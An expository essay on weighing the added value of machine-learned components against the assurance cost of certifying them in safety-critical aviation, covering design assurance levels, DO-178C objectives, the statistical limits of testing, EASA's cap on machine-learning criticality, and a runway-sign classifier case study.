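# Deciding whether to use machine learning in a safety-critical function: added value against assurance cost

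## Integrity levels, the cost of evidence, and what machine learning changes

A safety-critical system is one that can injure or kill people if it fails, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a car's brakes or a railway's signals. Before the system enters service, its maker has to produce evidence that it is fit for its purpose, and in aviation and rail an authority has to accept that evidence. The amount of evidence required depends on the integrity level, a grade that engineers give to a function or component according to how bad its failure would be. Software that moves an airliner's control surfaces requires a great deal of evidence, while software that plays films to passengers requires almost none.

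Machine learning does not fit easily into this arrangement. Conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, but a machine-learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. Engineers want learned components for tasks that conventional software does badly or not at all, such as finding a runway in a camera image, transcribing a controller's speech, or estimating a quantity that the aircraft has no sensor to measure. In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), specialists from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railways and elsewhere, observe that industry has so far applied machine learning only where it considered the benefits worth the extra risk.

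For a certified system, that judgement weighs added value against assurance cost. Added value is what the learned component provides beyond the best conventional alternative, in safety, capability or money. Assurance cost is the money, time and data needed to prove the component fit for its integrity level. The components considered here are trained before they enter service and stay frozen afterwards. Delseny and colleagues also adopt this restriction as a reasonable first step towards certification.

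### From a failure to a level

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out the reasoning for large aircraft. It accompanies *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that standardised the agency's criteria for assessing aircraft systems. Early in a project, engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the functions of the aircraft and of each system, work out how each could stop or malfunction, and trace the effect on the aircraft, its crew and the other people aboard. That effect is the failure condition. It belongs to one of five classes, each with an allowed probability and a Design Assurance Level (DAL).

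| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries; much more work for the crew | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
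| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation needed | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The last column belongs to DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, and comes up again below.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour is closer to a share of a budget than to a measurement. The usual derivation, given by the International Federation of Airworthiness, starts from an objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. It assumes that a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each gets a hundredth of the total. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability.

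An integrity level is assigned to a function. The FAA notes that failure conditions at the level of the whole aircraft do not depend on how engineers implement the function, so replacing a conventional algorithm with a neural network does not change the function's level. Functions that only warn the crew also have levels. The FAA treats the loss of a failure warning as a failure condition in its own right, classified as major unless the applicant can show otherwise. If an unannounced failure would be catastrophic, the combination of that failure and the loss of its warning must be as improbable as any other catastrophic failure condition.

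For software, the letter in the table indicates how rigorous the development process must be, and is not another way of writing the probability beside it. Engineers can estimate how often pumps and circuit boards wear out, but software does not wear out. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) points out that a program is either right or wrong for a given input, and seems to fail at random only because its inputs arrive at random. Engineers can find the errors in a simple device by testing every state. They cannot do this for a complex device, so the FAA instead accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and code, with a rigour that depends on the severity of the failure.

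This process does not produce a failure rate for software. *AFE 87* (2020), a study by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute with members from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, states that safety assessments therefore treat the software's contribution qualitatively. The unstated assumption is that the work done at the assigned level makes a dangerous design error unlikely enough. Developers build Level A software as if an error in it could destroy the aircraft, but nobody has shown that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

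Other industries grade in similar ways. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial control systems, has Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Unlike DALs, SILs set failure rates for the function. A function that runs continuously at SIL 4 must fail dangerously less than once in 10⁸ hours. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. An ASIL reflects how severe the harm could be, how often the driving situation arises, and whether the driver could still keep control. Railways also use SILs. Delseny and colleagues found that the European rail software standard, EN 50128, recognises artificial intelligence for tasks such as predicting faults and supporting maintenance, but recommends it only at SIL 0, below the graded levels.

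### What each level adds

DO-178C is a means of compliance, a method that regulators accept for showing that software satisfies the rules. It sets objectives, and the number that apply rises from 26 at level D to 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A, with most of the increase between D and C.

Level D mostly concerns the software's external behaviour. The developers write high-level requirements and test the finished program against them. Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues summarise it as a level where verification by tests is enough, in *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*.

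Level C adds 36 objectives, more than half of the final total, and most of them concern the software's internals. Developers must now check low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them. Reviewers compare these with the high-level requirements, compare the code with both, and trace each requirement to the lines that implement it. Level C is also the first level to require structural coverage, a measure of how much of the program the tests exercised. At this level, the tests must execute every statement.

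Level B adds seven more objectives. One is decision coverage, which requires tests to exercise every branch in the program both ways. The rest check that the requirements and design suit the computer on which the software will run, and that reviewers can verify the design and code. Level A adds two more objectives. One is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The other covers machine code that the compiler produced with no counterpart in the source. Perotto and colleagues describe the same gradient in terms of tracing, which extends to source code at levels C and B and to the executable program at level A.

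Stricter coverage criteria require more tests. Suppose a program acts if the wheels are down *and* the speed is low. Statement coverage requires one test, with both conditions true. Decision coverage requires a second test in which the program does not act. Level A requires a third, because testers must also show that either condition being false prevents the action. For a decision with eight conditions, Level A requires at least nine tests.

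The number of objectives at each level says little about cost, because a single objective may take an afternoon of review or a year of testing. The totals also don't show how many objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author must do the checking. Independence is required for 2 objectives at level D, 5 at C, 18 at B and 30 at A, so moving from C to B adds more work than the seven extra objectives suggest.

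For a learned component, the step from level D to level C matters most. Up to level D, most of the evidence is about behaviour, and engineers can test a neural network's behaviour much as they test anything else. From level C upwards, the evidence comes increasingly from inside the component, where a neural network provides little. Its code is mostly loops of multiplication and addition, and one camera image may execute nearly every statement. Full statement coverage is therefore easy to achieve but proves almost nothing, because the network's behaviour depends on the learned weights used in those loops.

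### Dividing a function between independent members

A function's level need not pass unchanged to every part that helps to perform it. ARP4754, the guideline for developing civil aircraft and systems, separates the level of a function from the level of an item, such as a piece of software. Where a failure condition arises only if two or more independent members of a system all go wrong, it permits lower levels for some of them:

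- For a level A function, one member stays at A and the others go no lower than C, or two members go to B.
- For a level B function, one member stays at B and the others go no lower than D, or two members go to C.
- For a level C function, one member stays at C, or two members go to D.

ARP4754 allows a pair of members to drop by only one level. If the two really failed independently, a designer could multiply their failure probabilities and claim a much larger gain. Butler and Finelli give a good reason for the caution. They argue that no experiment can establish independence between separately written programs at the extremely low failure rates that matter, and that earlier experiments with multiple versions did not support assuming it. Different teams make some of the same mistakes on the same hard inputs. An applicant who wants the lower levels therefore has to argue for independence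 through different requirements, different designs and an analysis of common causes.

This arrangement is called dissimilar redundancy, in which differently built components do the same job so that one error is unlikely to make them all fail. Two copies of a network do not qualify, and two networks trained on the same images may not either. Running identical software on several computers is a common defence against hardware faults, but AVSI notes that it works because engineers already trust the software. They have less of that trust in a learned component, and copying the component does not restore it.

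A runtime monitor is more promising. This is a simpler component with conventional assurance that checks the learned component in service and overrides or replaces its output. Much of the safety argument can then rest on the monitor and its fallback, and the learned component may be assigned a lower integrity level. AVSI found this workable as long as the monitor can catch bad behaviour in time. According to the same study, however, such a monitor is efficient only where ordinary avionics can already perform the function and learning adds efficiency or accuracy. Engineers most want machine learning for functions that conventional techniques cannot perform, and for these it is very difficult to build a simple monitor that detects wrong outputs. A monitor therefore tends to save the most on assurance where machine learning adds the least value. The fallback also costs money, since its makers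 have to show that it suffices in every situation the aircraft can meet.

### Why learned components do not fit

DO-178C evidence depends on a written account of what the component should do, and on people being able to follow that account into the code. The 2021 survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, by Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, identifies where machine learning fails to meet these conditions.

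With machine learning, the difficulty begins with the specification, which is incomplete. For a function that must find a runway in a camera image, nobody can write down every way a runway may look across all weather, light and sensor bias. Developers instead collect images, perhaps millions, and rely on the data to cover what the requirements leave out. They must then describe the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work, and show that the data represent it well. AVSI did not think a training set was an adequate substitute for a specification. A training set may have gaps, and nothing guarantees that it is representative. Changes to an image that are too slight for a human reviewer to notice can also alter a network's output, which is a problem because assurance relies heavily on human review, especially at the higher levels.

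Even where requirements exist, engineers cannot trace them to a network's trained parameters. In conventional software, an engineer can trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to the code that implements it. A trained network is one long arithmetic expression in which no single weight implements a requirement such as "detect runways in rain", and reviewers cannot say what any given weight is for.

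Tracing code to requirements also exposes code that no requirement called for, so that engineers can remove or explain it. When that trace is lost, mislabelled images, biased data or a poor training process can introduce unintended behaviour that goes unnoticed. Vidot and colleagues conclude that the usual activities cannot guarantee the absence of such behaviour. They do see promise in formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has some property. AVSI judged in 2020 that such proofs worked on small networks but required too much computation for networks that process images.

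Delseny and colleagues identified eight properties a learned system would need before anyone could certify it: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. They regard these as necessary but not sufficient. Several imply work for which existing standards have no objectives, such as collecting, cleaning and labelling data, or justifying the choice of model. One of the group's strategies was to look for learning techniques that avoid some of these difficulties, but the models that are easiest to assure are mostly not the ones people want for vision. In the group's comparison, linear models have good mathematical properties and are easy to interpret, but they perform poorly on complex inputs. Deep neural networks handle images well but have a great many parameters.

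The FAA has explored a different kind of rule that might help. Its Overarching Properties initiative, begun in 2016, would have an applicant demonstrate three properties by whatever method suits the technology: intent (the specified behaviour is the right behaviour), correctness (the implementation matches the specification) and innocuity (anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm). Learned components are weak on almost exactly these points, so AVSI judged that the framework changes the form of the argument without making it easier. Standards bodies have meanwhile worked on dedicated guidance. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing standards are compatible with machine learning and outlined what a new one would require, but in 2024 Perotto and colleagues wrote that there was still no standard for machine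 learning in onboard avionics. Without one, an applicant has to work out a method with the authority as well as follow it, which adds to the assurance cost.

Aviation has already faced a useful technique that was hard to assure: object-oriented programming, a style of software design that became standard in most of the industry. Two of its features, polymorphism and dynamic binding, let one name stand for several routines and leave the program to choose among them while it runs. This is convenient for programmers, but a reviewer can no longer tell from the source code which routine will run, so tests and traces must cover every candidate. According to Vidot and colleagues, these features were never adopted in safety-critical systems, mostly because the added value did not justify the extra cost of development and validation (checking that the requirements are the right ones).

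They offer this as an observation from inside the industry, without cost figures, and "never" may be too strong. The precedent is still informative because nobody had banned the technique. RTCA, the body that publishes DO-178C, issued a supplement on object-oriented software in 2011, so developers had an approved way to use it, but on this account few thought it worth the cost. The comparison with machine learning is imperfect because object orientation mainly made programmers' work easier and gave the aircraft no new abilities. Machine learning can provide functions that have no conventional equivalent, so its added value may be much larger.

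### How far testing can go

If nobody can inspect a component's internal workings in the usual way, the natural response is to test its behaviour for longer. A short calculation shows how much assurance this can provide.

Suppose a component fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If it has run that long without failing, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a run would have had a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/T, or about 3/T.

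Testers need 300,000 hours without a failure to claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Fifty units running day and night would accumulate that in 250 days. For 10⁻⁷ they need 30 million hours, which would take the same fifty units 68 years. For 10⁻⁹ they need three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years on a single unit. These are minimums, because a single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/T, which increases the 300,000 hours to roughly 474,000.

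The hours count only under strict conditions. Inputs during the test must have the same distribution as inputs in service, which is hard to establish for a camera that will see weather nobody recorded. Somebody must notice every failure. The component must also stay unchanged, so in this calculation a retrained network starts again from zero hours. AVSI recommends recertifying every update to a learned component before it goes into service.

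Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion with a slightly different calculation. For a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, they calculated that a tester should expect to wait 10¹⁰ hours for a single failure, which is over a million years with one unit and 114 years with ten thousand. They also examined an apparent shortcut, reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from the history of bugs its developers have found and fixed. They fitted such a model to one experimental program and calculated that developers would have to remove 23 bugs before the model predicted an adequate rate, and that the last one alone would take some 340,000 years to appear.

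In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to show that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for T hours without failure should give it only about an even chance of surviving another T hours. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

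Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, partly dissents in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk, but he thinks quantification is unlikely to be practical in every case. Butler and Finelli's figures leave some room for this view, because the amount of testing depends on the number of inputs. A system that receives one input a day needs far fewer test cases than a flight control computer that receives ten a second. They calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, the daily system would need about 1.3 years of testing and the flight control computer over a million years. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input,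 and that somebody has to determine whether every answer was correct. For a vision function, that means knowing what was in each image.

Testing can therefore supply much of the evidence at around 10⁻⁵ per hour, but not at 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹. This limit matters less for conventional software, because evidence from inside the program can make up for what testing can't show. A learned component lacks much of that evidence. The probabilities in the FAA's table apply to a whole failure condition, and the rest of the system may compensate for many of a network's errors. Engineers must therefore first work out what error rate the target implies for the model, as the designers of camera-based landing systems have had to do.

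### Gain against cost

Certification treats the safety target as a constraint, rather than weighing safety on the same scale as capability, money and risk. A design that misses the target is rejected, however much it would earn or however many flight delays it would prevent. Among the designs that meet the target, the engineer looks for the largest V − C, where V is a design's added value and C is its extra assurance cost over the conventional alternative. If V − C is not positive for any learned design, the engineer chooses the conventional alternative.

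Even rules that look more flexible set a minimum of this kind. Delseny and colleagues describe a French railway principle under which a new system is acceptable if its differences from a comparable existing one bring no new risks and increase no old ones. British safety law says risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", but cost can justify stopping further reductions only when the risk is already tolerable.

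A drawback of this ordering is that a learned function might prevent many accidents and cause a few, but a hazard assessment that looks only at what happens when the function misbehaves leaves out the accidents it prevents. Someone who cares about total deaths could reasonably object. At the higher levels, the objection seems to me mostly answered by the fact that the promised benefit depends on the same performance figures that nobody has yet been able to establish. The objection is stronger at the lower levels, where the targets are also within reach.

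Before comparing a learned design with a conventional one, it helps to check whether the on-board system needs machine learning at all. AVSI describes using machine learning as a design aid, for example to tune the gains in a flight control loop. Engineers then fix the resulting numbers in a conventional controller and use conventional methods to verify it, which means checking that it meets its requirements. This approach keeps some of the added value while avoiding nearly all of the extra assurance cost.

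All figures in the following example are invented. A company plans to equip 400 aircraft with a device that it can build with or without a learned component. The learned version is worth €20,000 more per aircraft over its life, or €8 million in all, before assurance costs. The example compares using the same device for a function at level D, C or B.

| Level of the function | Assurance, conventional | Assurance, learned | Extra cost | Added value | Net gain | Aircraft needed to break even |
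|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | €0.5 million | €2 million | €1.5 million | €8 million | +€6.5 million | 75 |
| C | €1.5 million | €6.5 million | €5 million | €8 million | +€3 million | 250 |
| B | €2 million | €17 million | €15 million | €8 million | −€7 million | 750 |

The device and its users are the same in every row. The learned version covers its cost at levels D and C, but at B it would need nearly twice as many customers to do so. Even that estimate assumes that €17 million would buy adequate evidence. No amount may be enough, because testing cannot show that a system meets the target for a hazardous failure, and Europe's aviation regulator also limits how critical a machine-learned component may be.

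The company could try to make the level B project profitable by dividing the function. ARP4754 allows it to use two independent members at level C, one learned and one conventional. Assurance costs €6.5 million for the learned member, €1.5 million for the conventional one and, say, €0.5 million for the argument that they are independent. The total is €8.5 million, which is €6.5 million more than the €2 million for the all-conventional device, and the project now makes a profit of €1.5 million. But the conventional member will sometimes overrule the learned one when the learned one is right. If this loses a quarter of the added value, €2 million, the project loses €0.5 million and the company should build the conventional device.

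## Europe's limit on how critical a machine-learned component may be

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and their equipment, will for now refuse a machine-learned component at either of the two highest airborne criticality levels, however much value it adds.

EASA set this limit in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, whose second issue came out in March 2024. The paper gives applicants an early view of what EASA may expect. It is not law, and meeting all its objectives does not guarantee approval. However, EASA can apply its contents to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle questions that existing rules leave open.

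### What EASA accepts

The limit applies to an "AI/ML constituent", EASA's term for a bounded group of hardware and software that supports one function. The group includes at least one item containing a trained model, along with the conventional software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. With supervised learning, where the training data are labelled with the right answers, EASA accepts the constituent only if none of its items is at level A or B. With unsupervised learning, where the algorithm searches unlabelled data for structure, items have to be at level D.

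Ground systems, such as air traffic control software, have two scales of their own, the assurance level (AL) and the software assurance level (SWAL). EASA's table of objectives aligns both with the airborne DAL.

| AL (ground) | SWAL (ground) | DAL (airborne) | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | No | No |
| 2 | – | B | No | No |
| 3 | 2 | C | Airborne only | No |
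| 4 | 3 | – | Yes | No |
| 5 | 4 | D | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, components at DAL C and SWAL 2 face the same objectives, yet EASA accepts the airborne component at DAL C and refuses the ground component at SWAL 2. Neither passage that states the limit gives a reason. One possible reason is that EASA excluded the top two grades of each scale, and SWAL 2 lines up with DAL C because SWAL has no grade corresponding to DAL B. Another is that an air traffic system deserves more caution because it serves many aircraft at once. Both are guesses, and a ground supplier with a component at SWAL 2 has to plan for a refusal either way.

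EASA bases the overall limit on its lack of operational experience with its own guidance and on the fact that some of the harder objectives at the highest levels still lack a means of compliance. For unsupervised learning, it adds that some methods are even less mature. These reasons concern the available evidence, and EASA does not claim that a learned component at level B would be unsafe. It says it will revisit the limit as experience grows.

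A further rule forbids reducing the assurance level of items within the constituent, including the reductions ARP4754 allows for independent members. A developer therefore cannot keep a neural network at level D by placing a level C filter after it in the same constituent. It is less clear whether the rule also applies beyond the constituent. In the invented example of the 400 aircraft, the company's last design paired a learned member with a conventional one, both at level C. That design is still possible if the rule applies only inside the constituent. If the rule also prevents a learned item from being assigned a lower level because of the architecture around it, the learned member stays at level B and EASA refuses it. The company should ask which reading applies before it pays for the design. The same question affects the next case, a runway-sign reader that needs two networks to reach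 level C.

### A second scale, for authority

Besides the assurance level, EASA grades each system by how much authority it has, and calls this grade the AI level.

| AI level | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | The person, with better information | The person |
| 1B, cognitive assistance | The person, with help in choosing | The person |
| 2A, cooperation | The person, or the system under the person's direction, towards the person's goal | The system can act, and the person can override it |
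| 2B, collaboration | The person or the system, towards a goal they share | The system can act, and the person can override it |
| 3A, advanced automation with a human safeguard | The system, with a person monitoring remotely | The system |
| 3B, advanced automation without supervision | The system | The system |

The 2024 paper covers AI Levels 1 and 2. It treats a system's AI level as largely independent of its assurance level, so a Level 1A system can be safety-critical. For example, a display that shows pilots where the runway is would be safety-critical if they might follow it into the ground. The limit on criticality depends only on the assurance level. EASA would refuse such a display at assurance level B, even though a pilot makes every decision, and could accept a Level 2B system at assurance level D.

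A higher assurance level requires more evidence about the data and the model, and more checking by someone other than the author, while a higher AI level requires more work on human factors, such as how the person and the system divide tasks and how the person catches errors. Some objectives apply at every AI level, while others begin at 1B, 2A or 2B. A company can therefore avoid some assurance work by leaving decisions to the pilot, but this will not bring a level B item within the limit unless it also makes a failure less severe.

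Some of the assurance work does not depend on how critical the component is. EASA requires a full trustworthiness analysis for every application, with safety, security and ethics-based assessments. The ethics-based assessment includes environmental impact and whether users will lose skills. A learned component at level D needs this analysis in addition to ordinary software assurance.

### From level D to level C

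EASA uses learning assurance to address the loss of tracing described earlier. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier EASA research report in which the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". EASA therefore looks for confidence in the data, the training process and the tests on the finished model. It wants evidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in that process, and that the model can handle inputs that were not used in training.

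For each objective, EASA's table shows whether the applicant must meet it at a given level, must meet it with independent checking, or may choose whether to meet it. Roughly two dozen objectives appear to be optional at level D but mandatory at level C. A selection of these shows where the extra work falls.

| Subject | Binding at both D and C | Apparently binding only from C upwards |
|---|---|---|
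| Data | Collect data that match the operational design domain (DM-01); keep training, validation and test data apart (DM-06) | Verify that the domain and the data sets are appropriate (DM-08) |
| Training | Set requirements for training (LM-02) and document its result (LM-05) | Qualify the training environment (LM-03); show that training is reproducible (LM-07); analyse the stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11) |
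| Trained model | Measure performance on test data (LM-09); verify behaviour against requirements (LM-10); check stability (LM-12) and robustness (LM-13) | Give bounds on generalisation (LM-04) and verify them on test data (LM-14); confirm that verification is complete (LM-16) |
| Service | Identify data to record for continuing safety assessment (SA-02) | Build in monitoring of inputs, outputs and confidence (EXP-05 to EXP-07) |

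EASA's treatment of unsupervised learning supports this reading for LM-04. One reason the agency gives for limiting unsupervised models to level D is that generalisation bounds are immature, which makes sense only if a developer at level D doesn't need the bounds.

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can perform on new inputs than on the data that trained it. In the simplest textbook version, training can end in any one of M possible models, and the developers have n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate of the resulting model exceeds its error rate on those examples by no more than

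√((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has at most 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 22 million. Keeping the gap within one percentage point would require about 110 billion examples. Sharper bounds exist, but the calculation shows why a guarantee based on training data is hard to obtain for a large network.

Testing on fresh data takes far fewer examples. Once the network is frozen, there is only one model to consider (M = 1), and about 15,000 independent examples limit the gap to one percentage point with 95% confidence. Limiting it to a tenth of that takes a hundred times as many examples, or 1.5 million. Successive frames from the same landing are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene.

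Under LM-12, engineers change the inputs to the finished network slightly and check that its outputs also change only slightly. LM-11 concerns the algorithm that produced the network. If a small change in the training data yields a very different network, good results from one training run may be partly due to luck. Checking this can mean training the network many times, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

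Coverage of the operational design domain may be the hardest item on the list. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach that EASA suggests, dividing the domain into small boxes and checking data density and model stability in each. Ten conditions, such as altitude, sun angle and visibility, with ten ranges each, produce ten billion boxes. The paper, published two years after EASA wrote the objectives, calls the evidence of completeness under DM-08 and LM-16 a significant engineering hurdle.

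EASA warns that current technology may not be able to meet everything in its guidance. So although the limit permits learned components at level C, budgets for them are much less certain than budgets for conventional software at the same level.

### What followed the concept paper

EASA began turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 for public comment. EASA presents the proposal as aviation's response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the draft left room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas, and that a second proposal would follow in 2026. NPA 2025-07 contains general requirements for trustworthy AI, and the second proposal is meant to connect them to existing aviation rules. The regulations EASA lists as affected by its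 rulemaking task include those on aircrew, air traffic controllers, ground equipment, aerodromes and drone airspace.

The new draft still limits criticality in some way. In Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes the proposal as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems". The proposal also excludes learning in service, but developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

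The current limit is harder to establish. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a blog about drone rules, lists systems with "catastrophic failure potential" among the exclusions and gives assurance levels from AL 2 to AL 6 for the systems in scope. If AL 2 still corresponds to DAL B, as it did in 2024, EASA has raised the limit by one level and would now consider learned components at DAL B. But the blog does not relate the new levels to DALs, and its summary is not a sound basis for planning a certification. EASA's statement to Halldale supports only the weaker conclusion that it has not removed the limit.

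The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, took a stricter position in the same Halldale article. It warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical contexts, and it considers "black box" systems unsuitable there. It objects to the AI level at least as much as to the assurance level, so a lower limit on criticality would not satisfy it.

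In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a post on mefby's personal blog, describes the change most relevant to the limit, which it calls "net safety benefit". An applicant who demonstrates that a system makes operations safer overall could earn a reduction of one assurance level. The reduction would have a floor, would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and would need approval from a dedicated EASA board. The blog's account also needs checking against the draft before anyone relies on it, and the draft may change after consultation.

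The second rulemaking proposal seems late. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not list it at the end of May 2026. EASA's (2026) paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities mentions NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03, but no second proposal. An applicant in autumn 2026 is therefore still working with drafts and a concept paper, and the 2024 limit remains the safest basis for planning.

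### The industry standard and other approaches

One of EASA's two reasons for the limit, the missing means of compliance, may soon weaken. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, have been preparing a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. In its 2024 paper, EASA counts on this work, among other sources, to supply the means of compliance. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that on 2 October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December. After publication, regulators will still have to decide whether to accept it and up to what level. Agreeing on a procedure for bounding a network's errors also cannot make the bounds tighter.

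*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, cites EASA's new draft alongside the US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024. The roadmap sets no ceiling by DAL and has no equivalent of EASA's levelled objectives. It sets out principles, under which the FAA intends to work within existing safety rules and industry standards, begin with lower-risk uses, and treat systems that are frozen before service separately from those that keep learning. American applicants therefore have more room to propose a component at level B, but they know less about what evidence would be enough. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets still has to design for the European limit.

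In industrial safety, by contrast, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, has no cut-off by integrity level. It distinguishes between AI used within a safety function, AI used as a tool during development, and AI used in some other part that affects safety indirectly or not at all. It also sorts techniques into three classes. Class I techniques fit existing safety standards. Class II techniques do not fully fit, but engineers can find additional methods to make up the difference. For Class III techniques, there are no known adequate methods.

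The two approaches differ on simple models. A linear model with a dozen learned coefficients might belong in Class I, because an engineer can analyse it completely. EASA's limit is crudest here, because it treats that model like a deep network with millions of weights, even though Delseny and colleagues found linear models mathematically well behaved. The limit's advantage is that a DAL comes from a safety assessment that the authority already reviews, whereas a developer has an interest in placing its own technique in a lenient class. TR 5469 is also only informative, though ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, to turn its ideas into requirements.

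### Whether the limit is in the right place

The 2024 limit falls between levels C and B, close to the point where, by the earlier calculation, testing can no longer supply most of the evidence. That is probably the best argument for the limit, although EASA does not make it. Above level C, an applicant would have to rely on evidence from inside the network, and the means of compliance for that kind of evidence are missing. Announcing the limit in advance also saves applicants from paying for evidence that could never be enough.

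The functions nearest to approval suggest that machine learning can still be useful within the limit. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In on First AI System Certifications*, expected the first approvals to go to systems that alert pilots to a possible runway overrun, followed by traffic detection (discussed in a later case). Such systems warn the crew, who continue to fly the aircraft.

The main objection to the limit is that, like hazard assessments, it does not count the accidents a component prevents. EASA told the September conference that some AI applications reduce risk in ways that conventional methods cannot. The net safety benefit, if it survives consultation, would partly remedy this. It is a sensible approach because a few thousand recorded or simulated encounters may show how often a system helps. Establishing how often the system does rare and serious harm takes millions of hours, so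 an applicant may be able to prove the benefit and still know very little about the harm. It is therefore prudent to cap the reduction at one level.

EASA's promise to revisit the limit depends on experience, which will accumulate faster for components carried on more aircraft. If 4,000 aircraft carry the same frozen component and each flies 3,000 hours a year, they will take two and a half years to log 30 million hours, the minimum for a hazardous failure condition. At the same rate, 400 aircraft would take 25 years. The limit also restricts the kind of experience gained, since components at levels C and D may perform easier tasks than those EASA would consider at level B. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 would let applicants gather data in "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real service without influencing it. That would allow a level B candidate to build up hours before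 anyone depended on it, provided that someone can afford to check whether its answers were right.

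## A runway-sign reader at two assurance levels

A taxiing pilot has to read taxiway and runway signs while watching for other traffic. Konstantin Dmitriev, Johann Schumann and Florian Holzapfel, of the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, built a prototype that finds these signs with a neural network. They wanted to know how far aviation's existing standards could cover such a component, and concluded that one network can reach DAL D and two different networks together can reach DAL C.

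The Runway Sign Classifier prototype is a case study of a hypothetical product, and no authority has approved it. Schumann (2022) presented it in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II* to the EUROCAE group writing the machine-learning standard, and acknowledged that learned systems had no recognised means of compliance even at low criticality.

### One network, three uses

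In the prototype described in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022), a forward-facing camera takes a picture, which the software shrinks to 128 by 128 pixels. YOLOv2, a compact object-detection network, draws a box around each sign and labels it as a mandatory instruction (red background) or information (yellow background). The software then cuts out each box and passes it to a character-recognition program, which reads the text.

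The network therefore only finds the signs. The study treats the step of reading them as conventional software, but its example, Tesseract, has used a trained network since 2018. A real project might therefore have to assure a second learned component.

The same network serves three possible products:

| Use | What happens when the network finds a sign | Proposed level |
|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | The system reads the sign aloud to the pilot | D |
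| Safety monitor | At a "do not enter" sign, the system warns the crew and then brakes if they do not react | C |
| Autonomy | The sign helps an aircraft without a pilot to locate and steer itself | B or A, depending on the type of aircraft |

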